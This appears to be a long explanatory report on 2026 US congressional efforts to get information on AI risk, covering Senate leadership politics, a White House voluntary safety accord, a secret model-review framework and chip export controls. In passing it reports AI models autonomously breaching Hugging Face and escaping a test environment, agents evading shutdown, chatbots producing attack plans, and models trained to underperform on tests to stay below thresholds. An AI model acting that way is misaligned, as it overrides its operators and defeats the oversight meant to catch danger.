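The November midterms gave Democrats majorities in both chambers. They will take control and gain subpoena power when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). John Hickenlooper of Colorado said the party could hold up to 56 of the 100 Senate seats after wins in Kansas, Mississippi and Texas. That would still be well short of the two-thirds needed to override a Trump veto.

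AI had become a voting issue by then. In an NBC News exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily in their choice of candidates for Congress, according to *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026). The figure is weak evidence of support for the safety measures that Warner or Hawley wanted, because the question grouped voters who were angry about electricity prices with those who feared losing control of AI. In the same poll, 76% opposed a new data center in their community.

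Chris Van Hollen of Maryland entered the race for majority leader on November 12 and put AI near the center of his campaign. He said at a November 19 news conference that the Senate "moves like a glacier" while the risks of AI approach like a "rushing stream" (Popli, 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*). Van Hollen wanted mandatory safeguards and liability for companies whose products cause harm. He also proposed changing congressional procedures so that powerful corporate interests could not hold up a bill indefinitely.

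Hickenlooper wrote to both candidates that day. He had just won reelection and had not said how he would vote (Frank and Scribner, 2026, *Colorado senators dodge Schumer question*), so each candidate had an incentive to give him a serious answer. In an interview a few days earlier, he had argued for racing China while regulating frontier models the way nuclear weapons and airplanes are regulated (Gioino, 2026, *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*).

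His letter, which Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) published, asked for a "day-one plan for responsible regulation". He wanted the plan to cover independent evaluation, national security dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and clear rules for holding companies accountable. He also asked the next leader to consider how to encourage competition and open-source development. He called the two years before the presidential election an "audition" in which Democrats had to show they could deliver.

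Van Hollen replied in a letter that he posted on X. As Giella (2026) reported in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, he promised to move bipartisan bills on AI safety, affordability and national security through the Senate, establish a bipartisan joint committee on AI and strengthen existing committees' oversight of the industry. His proposed legislation included mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, stronger export controls and a ban on forms of self-improvement that could let AI agents evade shutdown. The joint committee would include House members, unlike the Senate committee Hickenlooper had suggested.

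Van Hollen also wanted to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency that advised Congress on science and technology until lawmakers stopped funding it in 1995. He wanted the new office to be independent of the executive branch. Its staff could have explained technical findings to any senator without waiting for the administration to choose a speaker, but they would still have relied on agencies for classified information.

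Schumer is not known to have answered Hickenlooper in public. A spokesperson told Newsweek that Schumer had been working for months with incoming committee chairs on an AI agenda, so that Democrats could "hit the ground running" in January. The spokesperson promised a comprehensive bill to protect workers, consumers and national security while keeping the country's lead in innovation, but did not say what it would require, which made the promise much harder to check later than Van Hollen's commitments.

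Neither man is reported to have promised senators a briefing. Van Hollen's plan relied on committees and a new research office, and Schumer's spokesperson talked only about legislation. Schumer's omission is more surprising because he had asked for the briefing himself two months earlier and would soon be able to schedule one.

Schumer may have made more specific promises in private. *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (Associated Press, via MPR News, 2026) describes how Van Hollen argued his case publicly while Schumer built support in private conversations with senators.

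### Schumer's victory

Senate Democrats elected Schumer majority leader by 38 votes to 12 in a secret ballot on December 1, according to ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). It was their first contested leadership election in more than three decades. The voters included incoming senators but not departing ones.

The result does not show that Democrats preferred Schumer's approach to AI. MPR News reported that the two men agree on most issues, and Van Hollen mainly argued that the party needed a new face after Schumer's decade as leader. Schumer's allies pointed to the midterm victories and his experience dealing with Trump. Lee (2026) reports in *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer* that Peter Welch of Vermont and Ed Markey of Massachusetts said afterward that they had voted for Van Hollen for the sake of change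 and to give the caucus a choice. Because the ballot was secret, nobody outside the caucus can tell whether Hickenlooper's letter influenced any senator's vote, including his own.

Schumer and Van Hollen appeared together after the vote and promised to cooperate. Trump said that Schumer "deserves it", although he had written the week before that it would be "very hard" to work with him. Schumer's majority will at least let Democrats investigate the administration without its agreement. Hendrix and Jackson recorded that on November 23, after Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, incoming House speaker Hakeem Jeffries promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the company and the Commerce Department. On December 4, Broadband Breakfast's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reported that the party's plans for the new Congress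 went beyond that investigation.

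## How the administration responded and whether the briefing took place

There is no public record of the administration replying to Schumer. By early December, no official had publicly agreed to the briefing, refused it or offered speakers. This includes officials at the White House and at other offices that could have answered part of the demand, such as the national cyber director's office, the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department. By then, no known news report had mentioned a planned or completed briefing.

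President Trump posted about AI on the day of Schumer's demand, and two weeks later he signed a safety accord with six companies. Both dealt with regulation and did not address Schumer's request for information.

### Trump's "hoax" posts

Trump had begun to dismiss the warnings before Schumer made his demand. On September 13, at the end of a visit to Ireland, he acknowledged that AI needed some regulation but gave no specifics, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He attributed the warnings to "negative forces" without identifying them.

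On Monday he went much further, calling the idea that AI would take over the world a hoax and himself "the Hoax Buster" in six posts on his Truth Social network, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). He compared the fears to warnings about climate change and to the investigations of his links to Russia. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, during Huang's onstage interview at a technology conference in Los Angeles, and told the audience over the speaker that "the robots will not be taking over."

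Trump's posts appeared on the same day as Schumer's statement, but he was mainly responding to the AI executives. He accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'" and asked why the leaders of an industry would want regulation that could bankrupt them. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reported that Trump also accused Democrats of stoking the panic. In the posts quoted in the news accounts, he did not name Schumer or mention a briefing.

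Trump's posts dismissed the danger of AI escaping human control as a hoax, which could be read as an indirect refusal to send his cabinet to brief senators on it. Officials could still have briefed them on export controls and cyberattacks, which the demand also covered, without contradicting anything he had written. Trump had not denied that China wants American chips or that hackers use AI, and his main argument against regulation was that it would help China.

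The administration may also have seen the demand as a campaign tactic, though no official has given this as a reason for not replying. Basu reported that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had described the alarm about AI as the work of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. The week before, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop" linked to the election season. Anyone in the White House who agreed would have had little reason to help the Senate's leading Democrat seven weeks before the midterms.

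### The case for leaving AI companies alone

Taken together, Trump's September statements make a more serious argument than the word "hoax" suggests. He believed that the United States led China in AI and that regulation would give up that lead. He also thought outsiders would struggle to inspect the models, telling reporters on September 29 that "they're very complex" and that it was "very hard" to have somebody come in and get into them.

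Trump expected the government to catch anyone who misused a model, and he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Duball noted that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Trump did not explicitly say that existing regulatory powers were enough, but he claimed that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

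The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June is the best evidence for this view. The department used an existing export-control power, so Congress did not have to pass a new law, and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were offline within hours. A new regulator with its own rules and appeals might have taken weeks to do the same.

The same episode also shows how blunt the existing powers are, since an order aimed at foreign users cut off American customers too. The senators who wrote to the administration in August said the government later described the problem behind the order as a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The department and the company then negotiated in private for 18 days before the last restrictions ended.

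Criminal law has a different weakness because it usually needs a culprit. In the July breach of Hugging Face, nobody had told OpenAI's models to attack another company. Existing law may still cover such cases. Duball reported that OpenAI faces a class action under California's computer fraud law, whose plaintiffs argue that the models' autonomy is no defense. But a lawsuit begins after the damage, and neither the FBI nor the CIA is meant to check whether a commercial model is safe to release.

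Even if Trump was right about all of this, he had given no reason to refuse a briefing. An administration confident in its existing powers could describe them to senators in a secure room and give examples of their use. Senators also had some claim to this information, because the export-control power came from Congress. The five Democrats who wrote in August made this argument about the Anthropic order. When the executive branch uses authority Congress has delegated, they said, it must keep Congress "fully apprised of its actions and procedures."

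### The September 29 accord

Trump advanced his preferred alternative to regulation at a White House lunch with technology executives on September 29. The guests included Amodei, Huang, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sundar Pichai of Google, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Several cabinet members and House speaker Mike Johnson also attended. Afterward Trump took questions on the White House driveway for about half an hour with the executives lined up behind him.

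Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point document called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and Trump signed it as president. The document makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", as Roll Call reported, and then lists steps for doing so:

- The companies will adopt internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and will give the staff in charge enough power to act.
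- Those controls should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which is what happened at Hugging Face.
- Independent auditors will assess whether the systems work as their designers meant them to.
- An independent committee at board level will review internal reports on how well the controls are working.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but the White House did not announce a way to enforce it. When a reporter asked why the companies should be trusted to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people."

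The accord still had some value. Six competing companies had publicly promised independent audits, which safety advocates have long wanted, and it would now be more embarrassing for any of them to back out. According to Roll Call, the text also says it might make sense to turn the steps into binding rules one day, a surprising concession for Trump to sign two weeks after calling himself the only guardrail AI needed. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start".

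However, a New York Times report on the day of the lunch gave fresh reason to doubt self-policing. OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face breach, the newspaper reported, as Duball noted. Executives had pressed for faster testing, according to company emails seen by the newspaper. The accord relies on company leaders to keep its promises, and internal controls are of little use if those leaders can rush them.

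The administration also had political ties to some of the companies it was trusting. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political action committee aligned with Trump, The Straits Times reported. The donation doesn't prove that OpenAI bought lenient treatment, but it gives critics reason to ask whether it did. Among the public, 73% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken about ten days earlier worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% said that slowing AI development would be good.

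The accord was at most a partial answer to Schumer's first question. It described what companies would do to keep their models safe, but he had asked what the government was doing to test them. As reported, it did not cover chip sales to China or the defense of hospitals and power grids. The audits might eventually produce the kind of information he wanted, but the reported terms did not require anyone to share the results with Congress.

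Trump also made two announcements that could matter more to the Senate. He said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but did not suggest who might sit on it. He also promised to name a new official soon to lead White House AI policy. That official would at least give senators someone to invite, although presidents often resist letting White House advisers testify.

Johnson, who had heard the executives at lunch, promised "steady hands at the wheel" but no bill. He told reporters that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative ideas in an earlier report by a House AI task force, and he called consensus "elusive". If a report by lawmakers can become obsolete that quickly, they need up-to-date information from the people running the government's tests, though Johnson did not draw that conclusion.

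### What happened to other requests

Schumer was one of several lawmakers who asked the administration about AI between August and October. None of the other requests has a publicly known answer either, although some officials may have replied in private.

The five Democratic senators who wrote on August 3 had made the most precise request. They sent their letter to six officials: the secretaries of state, the treasury and commerce, the White House chief of staff, the president's science adviser and the national cyber director (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026). They asked for an unclassified response within 30 days of receipt, "with a classified annex if necessary". If the letter arrived on the day it was dated, the deadline was September 2, twelve days before Schumer spoke.

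The senators asked the administration to explain nine things, including what standards it uses to decide that a model is dangerous enough to restrict, which officials make that decision, and under what law. They asked whether a company that disagrees gets notice of the decision, a chance to present technical evidence, and a way to appeal. They also asked whether independent experts could take part in testing. Finally, they asked about informal pressure, such as officials telling a company to change a model and hinting at export controls if it refused.

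The administration could have put much of this in a public document, and its voluntary testing framework would have been a start. It had finalized the framework in August but still had not released it in the second week of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Two days after the date of the senators' letter, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described the safety measures as secret. The companies helping to design them therefore knew more about the government's plans than most senators did.

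The lack of a known answer to this letter is more informative than the lack of a known briefing, because a classified briefing could in theory take place without the public hearing of it. The senators had asked for an unclassified response, which they would have been free to publish, and they had already published their own letter. They would probably have quoted a substantial reply, whether to praise it or to attack it.

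Republican Todd Young of Indiana wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio on September 24. Young asked for formal discussions between the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, and AI developers and cybersecurity experts, according to Gold. The discussions were meant to improve understanding of the threats that AI poses to national security. Unlike the briefing Schumer demanded, they would have informed senators only if someone reported back to them.

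The White House lunch took place five days later, but there is no sign that it was a response to Young. He had asked for formal talks with security officials and cyber experts, while Trump hosted chief executives and ended the lunch with a press conference. If Young never got an answer, party loyalty cannot fully explain the administration's silence toward Congress. But a Republican senator can call a Republican secretary of state, so a private answer is more plausible for Young than for Schumer.

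In early October, Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts and another Democratic senator sent a letter asking how much influence the industry had over the unpublished testing framework. The question had become more pressing since the lunch, because the companies to be tested were now also the president's partners in a safety accord. Gold called the letter the latest sign that Democrats were not giving up on getting answers from the administration. It also shows that, three weeks after Schumer's demand, at least two senators still lacked the information they wanted or had it only in a form they could not discuss.

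The last request came from the House on October 29, when Jamie Raskin of Maryland and Robert Garcia of California, the senior Democrats on the Judiciary and Oversight committees, asked the White House for a closed-door briefing by November 11. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* that they were concerned with Trump's own use of chatbots. They cited press reports that Trump had spent hours in the Oval Office in December 2025 talking to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, and had asked it how Venezuelans would react to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro.

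Raskin and Garcia wanted to know what security protected such exchanges, who else could see them and whether the White House was keeping them. They argued that Trump's questions and the chatbot's answers were presidential records, which federal law requires the White House to preserve. They also suspected that AI had misled American forces in two cases, a strike on an Iranian school that killed 123 children and a near miss involving a misidentified ship that they said could have started a war with China. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) noted that there was no evidence that Grok had determined the later operation against Maduro.

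Like Schumer, Raskin and Garcia asked for a closed session, but their request was better designed because they put it in a letter to the president, listed the subjects and set a date. They had no more power than Schumer to insist on an answer, and no answer is publicly known. That weakens the case that naming a deadline would have helped Schumer much. Raskin and Garcia will be harder to ignore in January, once Democrats control the House.

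### Did the briefing take place?

The briefing probably did not take place. By early December there was no known announcement of a classified AI briefing for all senators since September 14, no official had been named as giving one, and no senator was known to have described attending. Schumer's statement gave no date or speakers, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China*, so reporters had no planned session to follow up on.

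The lack of public reports does not prove that no briefing took place. Officials can hold a classified briefing without telling the press, and senators are not allowed to repeat classified information. Reporters in Washington were also busy with an election, so a short session could have attracted little attention, particularly if AI was only one of several threats it covered.

The Senate's last classified AI briefing of this kind, however, was publicized. Schumer and three other senators, two of them Republicans, announced the 2023 AI briefings in a letter to their colleagues. He then promoted them in a speech, *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Announcing Historic and Vital All Senators Briefings*, calling them the first all-senators briefings on AI.

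About 70 senators attended the classified session on July 11, 2023. Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A 'Candid, Wake Up Call,' Schumer Says* named four of the speakers, including Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks and Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines. The next day, Schumer described the briefing to reporters as a "candid, wake up call." The date, speakers and attendance were not classified, so they could be made public.

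The comparison with 2023 is limited because Schumer controlled the Senate's schedule then, a Democrat was president, and he and the president both had reason to show they were taking AI seriously. The Trump administration had no such reason in 2026, after the president had called the fears a hoax, and it might have preferred a session without publicity.

But the administration alone would not have decided whether a briefing became public. An invitation to all senators reaches 100 offices, and Schumer had a strong motive to talk about the briefing. He could have claimed credit for forcing the administration to come, or complained that it had told him nothing, as he did within hours of the Iran briefing in June. A briefing won from a reluctant White House would also have helped him in his November contest with Chris Van Hollen, and he is not reported to have mentioned one.

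Even a restricted briefing can become public quickly. In October 2025, defense officials briefed only Republican senators about the boat strikes, and Democrats were protesting within two days.

The Senate's schedule also left few opportunities for a briefing. The Senate was in Washington for only a few weeks after September 14 before members went home to campaign, and it did not return until after the November 3 election. A briefing would have had to take place in the second half of September or the weeks from mid-November, when reporters covering Congress were asking senators about AI almost daily.

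A smaller session is harder to rule out because far fewer people would have known about it. Officials could have briefed Schumer alone, the party leaders, or the Intelligence Committee. They could also have sent senators a classified document. Any of these might have answered some of Schumer's questions, but he had asked for a briefing that every senator could attend.

### Sessions that could be mistaken for it

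Any confusion about whether Schumer got his briefing most likely comes from a private AI briefing that Bernie Sanders organized for senators of both parties. Sanders scheduled it for an hour on the afternoon of Wednesday, September 16, two days after Schumer's demand, so readers could easily have mistaken it for the one Schumer wanted.

Sanders had invited senators at least five days before Schumer made his demand, so Sanders's session cannot have been a response to it. In a letter to colleagues that Curi reported, Sanders wrote that Congress needed "SERIOUS discussions" about AI and promised them some of the world's leading experts. His speakers, Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, came from outside the government. Reports described the session as private, which does not mean classified, so senators would have been free to repeat what they heard unless the organizers asked them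 not to.

The experts could still tell senators things that officials might not. Cotra had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach as an independent researcher, so she could describe in detail how a group of models got out of a test environment. But neither she nor the other two experts could speak for the administration. Republicans may also have been wary of Sanders, the host, because he had proposed legislation to pause AI development. Curi and The Next Web wrote about the session before it was due to take place, and there is no known public account of how many senators attended.

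The White House held a closed lunch about AI on September 29, but nobody described it as a briefing for lawmakers. The executives had come to agree on a document with the president. House Speaker Johnson attended, and neither Roll Call nor The Straits Times named a senator among the guests.

In November, the incoming chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee was planning hearings on AI after government watchdogs tested the four most-used AI platforms, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*. All four had produced plans for a terrorist attack in the United States when asked. The hearings would let senators question witnesses about dangerous answers from chatbots, which bears on Schumer's question about severe risks. However, only one committee would hold them, and they would begin months after he asked for a briefing.

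Officials may also have to brief parts of Congress on the weaknesses in internet cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5, after first telling the government. The most sensitive details would probably go to the intelligence committees and the party leaders, so Schumer might well attend. The session would be highly relevant to his question about cyberattacks, but most senators would still not be briefed, and it would not explain how the government tests new models or keeps chips from China.

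## How much was already public on Schumer's three questions

By September 14, senators could already read much of what Schumer wanted officials to explain. The White House had published the order that set up its reviews of AI models, and the Commerce Department had published its export rules for chips. The outline of a federal plan against AI-enabled cyberattacks was more than three months old. Much less was public about results. Outsiders did not know which models officials had reviewed under the new process, what they had found, or whether the cyber plan had helped any hospitals.

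Officials had an obvious reason to keep some of this information secret, but much of it was unclassified and they had chosen not to publish it.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary reviews, on June 2. The full text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lays out the process as follows:

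1. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and the federal cybersecurity agency develop classified tests of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building crosses the threshold. The NSA director decides after consulting other officials, and a model that crosses it becomes a "covered frontier model".
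3. The developer can then let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

Under the order's wording, the 30-day period ends when the model goes to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. Several news accounts instead described the 30 days as a wait before public release.

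The order rules out any mandatory license for new models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that leaves gaps: a major developer might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days might be too short to find the dangers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with its directive on foreign users. A developer considering a refusal could reasonably conclude from this that cooperating was safer, even though the order did not require it.

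The tests in the order cover only cyber capabilities. Schumer had asked about potentially severe risks in general, but the order does not mention biological weapons or models that escape their operators' control. The Congressional Research Service saw a continuing shift from AI safety, such as making systems act on human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. The agencies could have added other dangers when they wrote the framework, but according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, the leaks suggested that it did not address many of the main safety concerns.

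### What was secret and what was merely unpublished

The agencies had 60 days to finish the tests and the framework, which made the deadline August 1. On August 3 a White House official announced that the agencies had completed the framework on time, but the official would not describe its contents or say when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

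The tests and the threshold are classified, but the framework is not. The official told reporters that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", as quoted in The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The order did not require the administration to publish the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details.

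OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft of the framework. On August 4, officials went over the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

Some of the framework's contents leaked within days. It applies to closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but apparently does not define either condition clearly. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment where officials log all access, and even the company's employees face restrictions on using it. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review. Axios reported these details, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy summarized them in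 a court filing, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026).

Excluding open models leaves a significant gap. A company can withdraw a closed model if it proves dangerous, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. The administration may have judged that a voluntary review would accomplish little, since Chinese developers release many open models and would be very unlikely to submit them to the NSA. That reasoning does not apply to open models from American companies.

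By the time Schumer spoke, the public could learn from the news roughly how the reviews worked, but not which companies had agreed to take part, which models had been reviewed, who the trusted partners were or what law the administration was relying on. None of those missing details appears to have been classified.

By early December there was still no known published version of the framework.

### The lawsuit for disclosure

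Protect Democracy, which campaigns against authoritarian government, had tried to get the framework through the courts before Schumer made his demand. On August 7 it sent requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records, to the national cyber director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. It asked for the framework's text, the names of the companies and the legal authority, as well as the same records about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software flaws.

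Protect Democracy had received no documents by September 1, when it sued all four agencies. Only the cyber director's office had addressed the request, saying it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy asked the court to make the agencies finish their searches by September 15, the day after Schumer's demand, and hand over the records by September 30. No ruling or release of records is publicly known.

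Protect Democracy deliberately did not ask for anything classified. Its *Complaint* (2026) seeks the procedures and the terms of participation, not the tests or the threshold. The government would therefore find it difficult to refuse on national security grounds, although it could still invoke other exemptions, such as the one for companies' confidential business information.

Protect Democracy argued that Congress cannot oversee a program without seeing its terms, and that courts cannot review decisions they cannot identify. It also argued that delay would make the records much less useful. Developers release new frontier models every few weeks or months, and officials may apply the unpublished rules to each one.

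California state senator Josh Becker gave a declaration supporting the suit, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The state's legislators were about to vote on their own AI standards without having seen the federal ones, so they could not know whether the two would conflict.

### Who does the testing

The government had been more open about its testing earlier in the year. Its main testing unit was a small Commerce Department division, known until the summer as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In May the department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Under earlier agreements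 with Anthropic and OpenAI, the department's standards institute received major new models before and after their release.

The center also used to publish reports on how safely some AI systems performed, but it stopped. In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on a directive that curbed the center's public reporting. The directive came as officials grew more worried that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. So when Schumer asked how the government tests models, the government was publishing less about its testing than it had in the spring.

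The center's position changed again in October. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center.

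On November 8 the Associated Press reported that center officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relied on two former officials. The Information had relied on a White House official and a senior Commerce official, so the two accounts support each other, although neither outlet named its sources.

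Critics worry that the White House could alter or tone down the center's findings to please the AI industry. The center had been at some distance from the White House staff who deal with the AI companies on policy, though it was never fully independent, because it belongs to a department whose secretary the president appoints. Outsiders would also find it hard to notice such changes, since the center no longer publishes the reports in which they might show.

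Other people quoted by the Associated Press saw an advantage in the new arrangement, because being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money, both of which it needs. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The administration hired and fired a director within days in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. Since then, the head of the center's parent institute has also been its acting director.

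The White House did not answer the Associated Press' specific questions about the center. It said Trump had established a "Super Intelligence Force" ("Super Intelligence" is his preferred term for AI) and had asked his council of science advisers for a report on risks. That report could answer part of Schumer's first question if Trump publishes it.

### Should the tests be secret?

The government has good reasons to keep its test methods secret. A detailed test of hacking ability shows how to get a model to hack, and attackers could use a list of unfixed weaknesses. Developers who saw the tests in advance could also train a model to do badly on them and stay under the threshold. The threshold might reveal what the NSA considers difficult, and therefore something about the agency's own abilities.

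Protecting the companies that take part is another argument for secrecy. The review is voluntary, so companies may stay away if they think officials will reveal how their models work. The Congressional Research Service warned that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. Publishing the names of the trusted partners could also attract attackers by showing them which companies had early access to the most powerful models.

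The main argument against secrecy is that nobody outside the government can judge whether the tests are sound. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. If the agency set the threshold too high, a dangerous model could avoid review without any outside expert being able to notice.

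The federation proposes keeping the tests classified. Federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money, would assess the testing standards. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants the Commerce Department's standards institute to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

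This proposal is sensible but has two weaknesses. An additional assessor would take time, and the whole review lasts at most 30 days. The research centers also work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and might hesitate to tell an important client that its tests are bad. Even so, involving them would make it more likely that someone catches an error.

Secrecy also affects competition, because the large companies that met with officials have seen the rules, while a new competitor has to guess at them. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision to withhold it "baffling".

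Protect Democracy pointed out that safety researchers do not know whether the government tests for the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face breach. Researchers could therefore spend months on a test that the government already runs, or wrongly assume that it runs one.

The arguments for secrecy are convincing for the tests and for weaknesses developers have not yet fixed, but much less so for the framework. A hacker would gain little from knowing how a company applies for a review or appeals a decision, and the government has already shown it to several competing companies. The White House official who declined to publish the framework gave no security reason in the remarks reporters quoted.

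Schumer could therefore have asked for the framework in public. A classified briefing would have been more useful for learning which models crossed the threshold, whether any developer had refused a review, and what officials did when a model performed badly. Officials could also have told senators whether anyone in the government was testing for loss of control.

### Chips and China

The rules behind Schumer's second question were far easier to find. The Commerce Department publishes its export controls, and since October 2022 they have required a license to send China the most advanced AI chips or the equipment for making them. Chinese companies also need a license to buy such chips for data centers they own outside China.

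For several years the department generally refused these licenses. In January 2026, after Trump decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, the department published a rule allowing case-by-case review of applications for chips of about that power. Among other conditions, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and a seller could not ship more than half as much computing power to China as it sold to American customers. More powerful chips remained off limits.

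These conditions were public, but it was harder to find out how the department applied them because it keeps individual license applications confidential. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it must give that information to a congressional committee with jurisdiction if the chair or the senior minority member asks for it. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, could therefore request license records without any Republican votes. She could not have shared them freely, and the department might have been slow to respond, but she had a much stronger legal claim to the records than Schumer had to a briefing.

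The controls also had a well-known gap. They covered the sale and shipment of chips, but a Chinese company could often rent time on chips that someone else owned. If a non-Chinese company bought Nvidia chips for a data center in Southeast Asia, a Chinese AI developer could train a model on them over the internet without the chips ever entering China.

The Commerce Department tried to close this gap on November 19, two months after Schumer's demand. Its new rule requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). The department issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency considers public comments. This suggests that the department did not want to give Chinese companies months to prepare.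 There is no evidence that Schumer's demand prompted the rule.

Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI company, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, as it could under the rule, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Whether Moonshot loses it depends on enforcement. A data center operator may not know who is behind a customer registered in a third country, and some operators may prefer not to ask. As of December 3, Congress was still considering stricter chip controls in the annual defense bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

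Schumer also asked about other critical technology, which could include the models themselves. A spy who copied a finished American model would save China the cost of training one. Three days after signing the June order, Trump told the Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies to help companies secure their data centers and AI technology. The Congressional Research Service described that directive and noted that Congress could oversee the work.

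This question was best suited to a classified session. The rules were public, but only officials could give senators intelligence on how many chips smugglers were getting into China, what the Chinese military was doing with them, and whether Chinese hackers had broken into American AI companies.

### The federal plan against cyberattacks

Schumer's third question also had a partial public answer in the cyber defense section of Executive Order 14409. That section, which drew less attention than the testing of models, gave the federal cybersecurity agency 30 days, until July 2, to issue binding instructions for protecting civilian government networks. The agency also had to help state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get better security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities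 as examples.

It does not name election systems or schools, which Schumer had listed. Its general language about state and local governments presumably covers both, since those governments run most of them. Schumer had good reason to want a more specific answer before the midterms.

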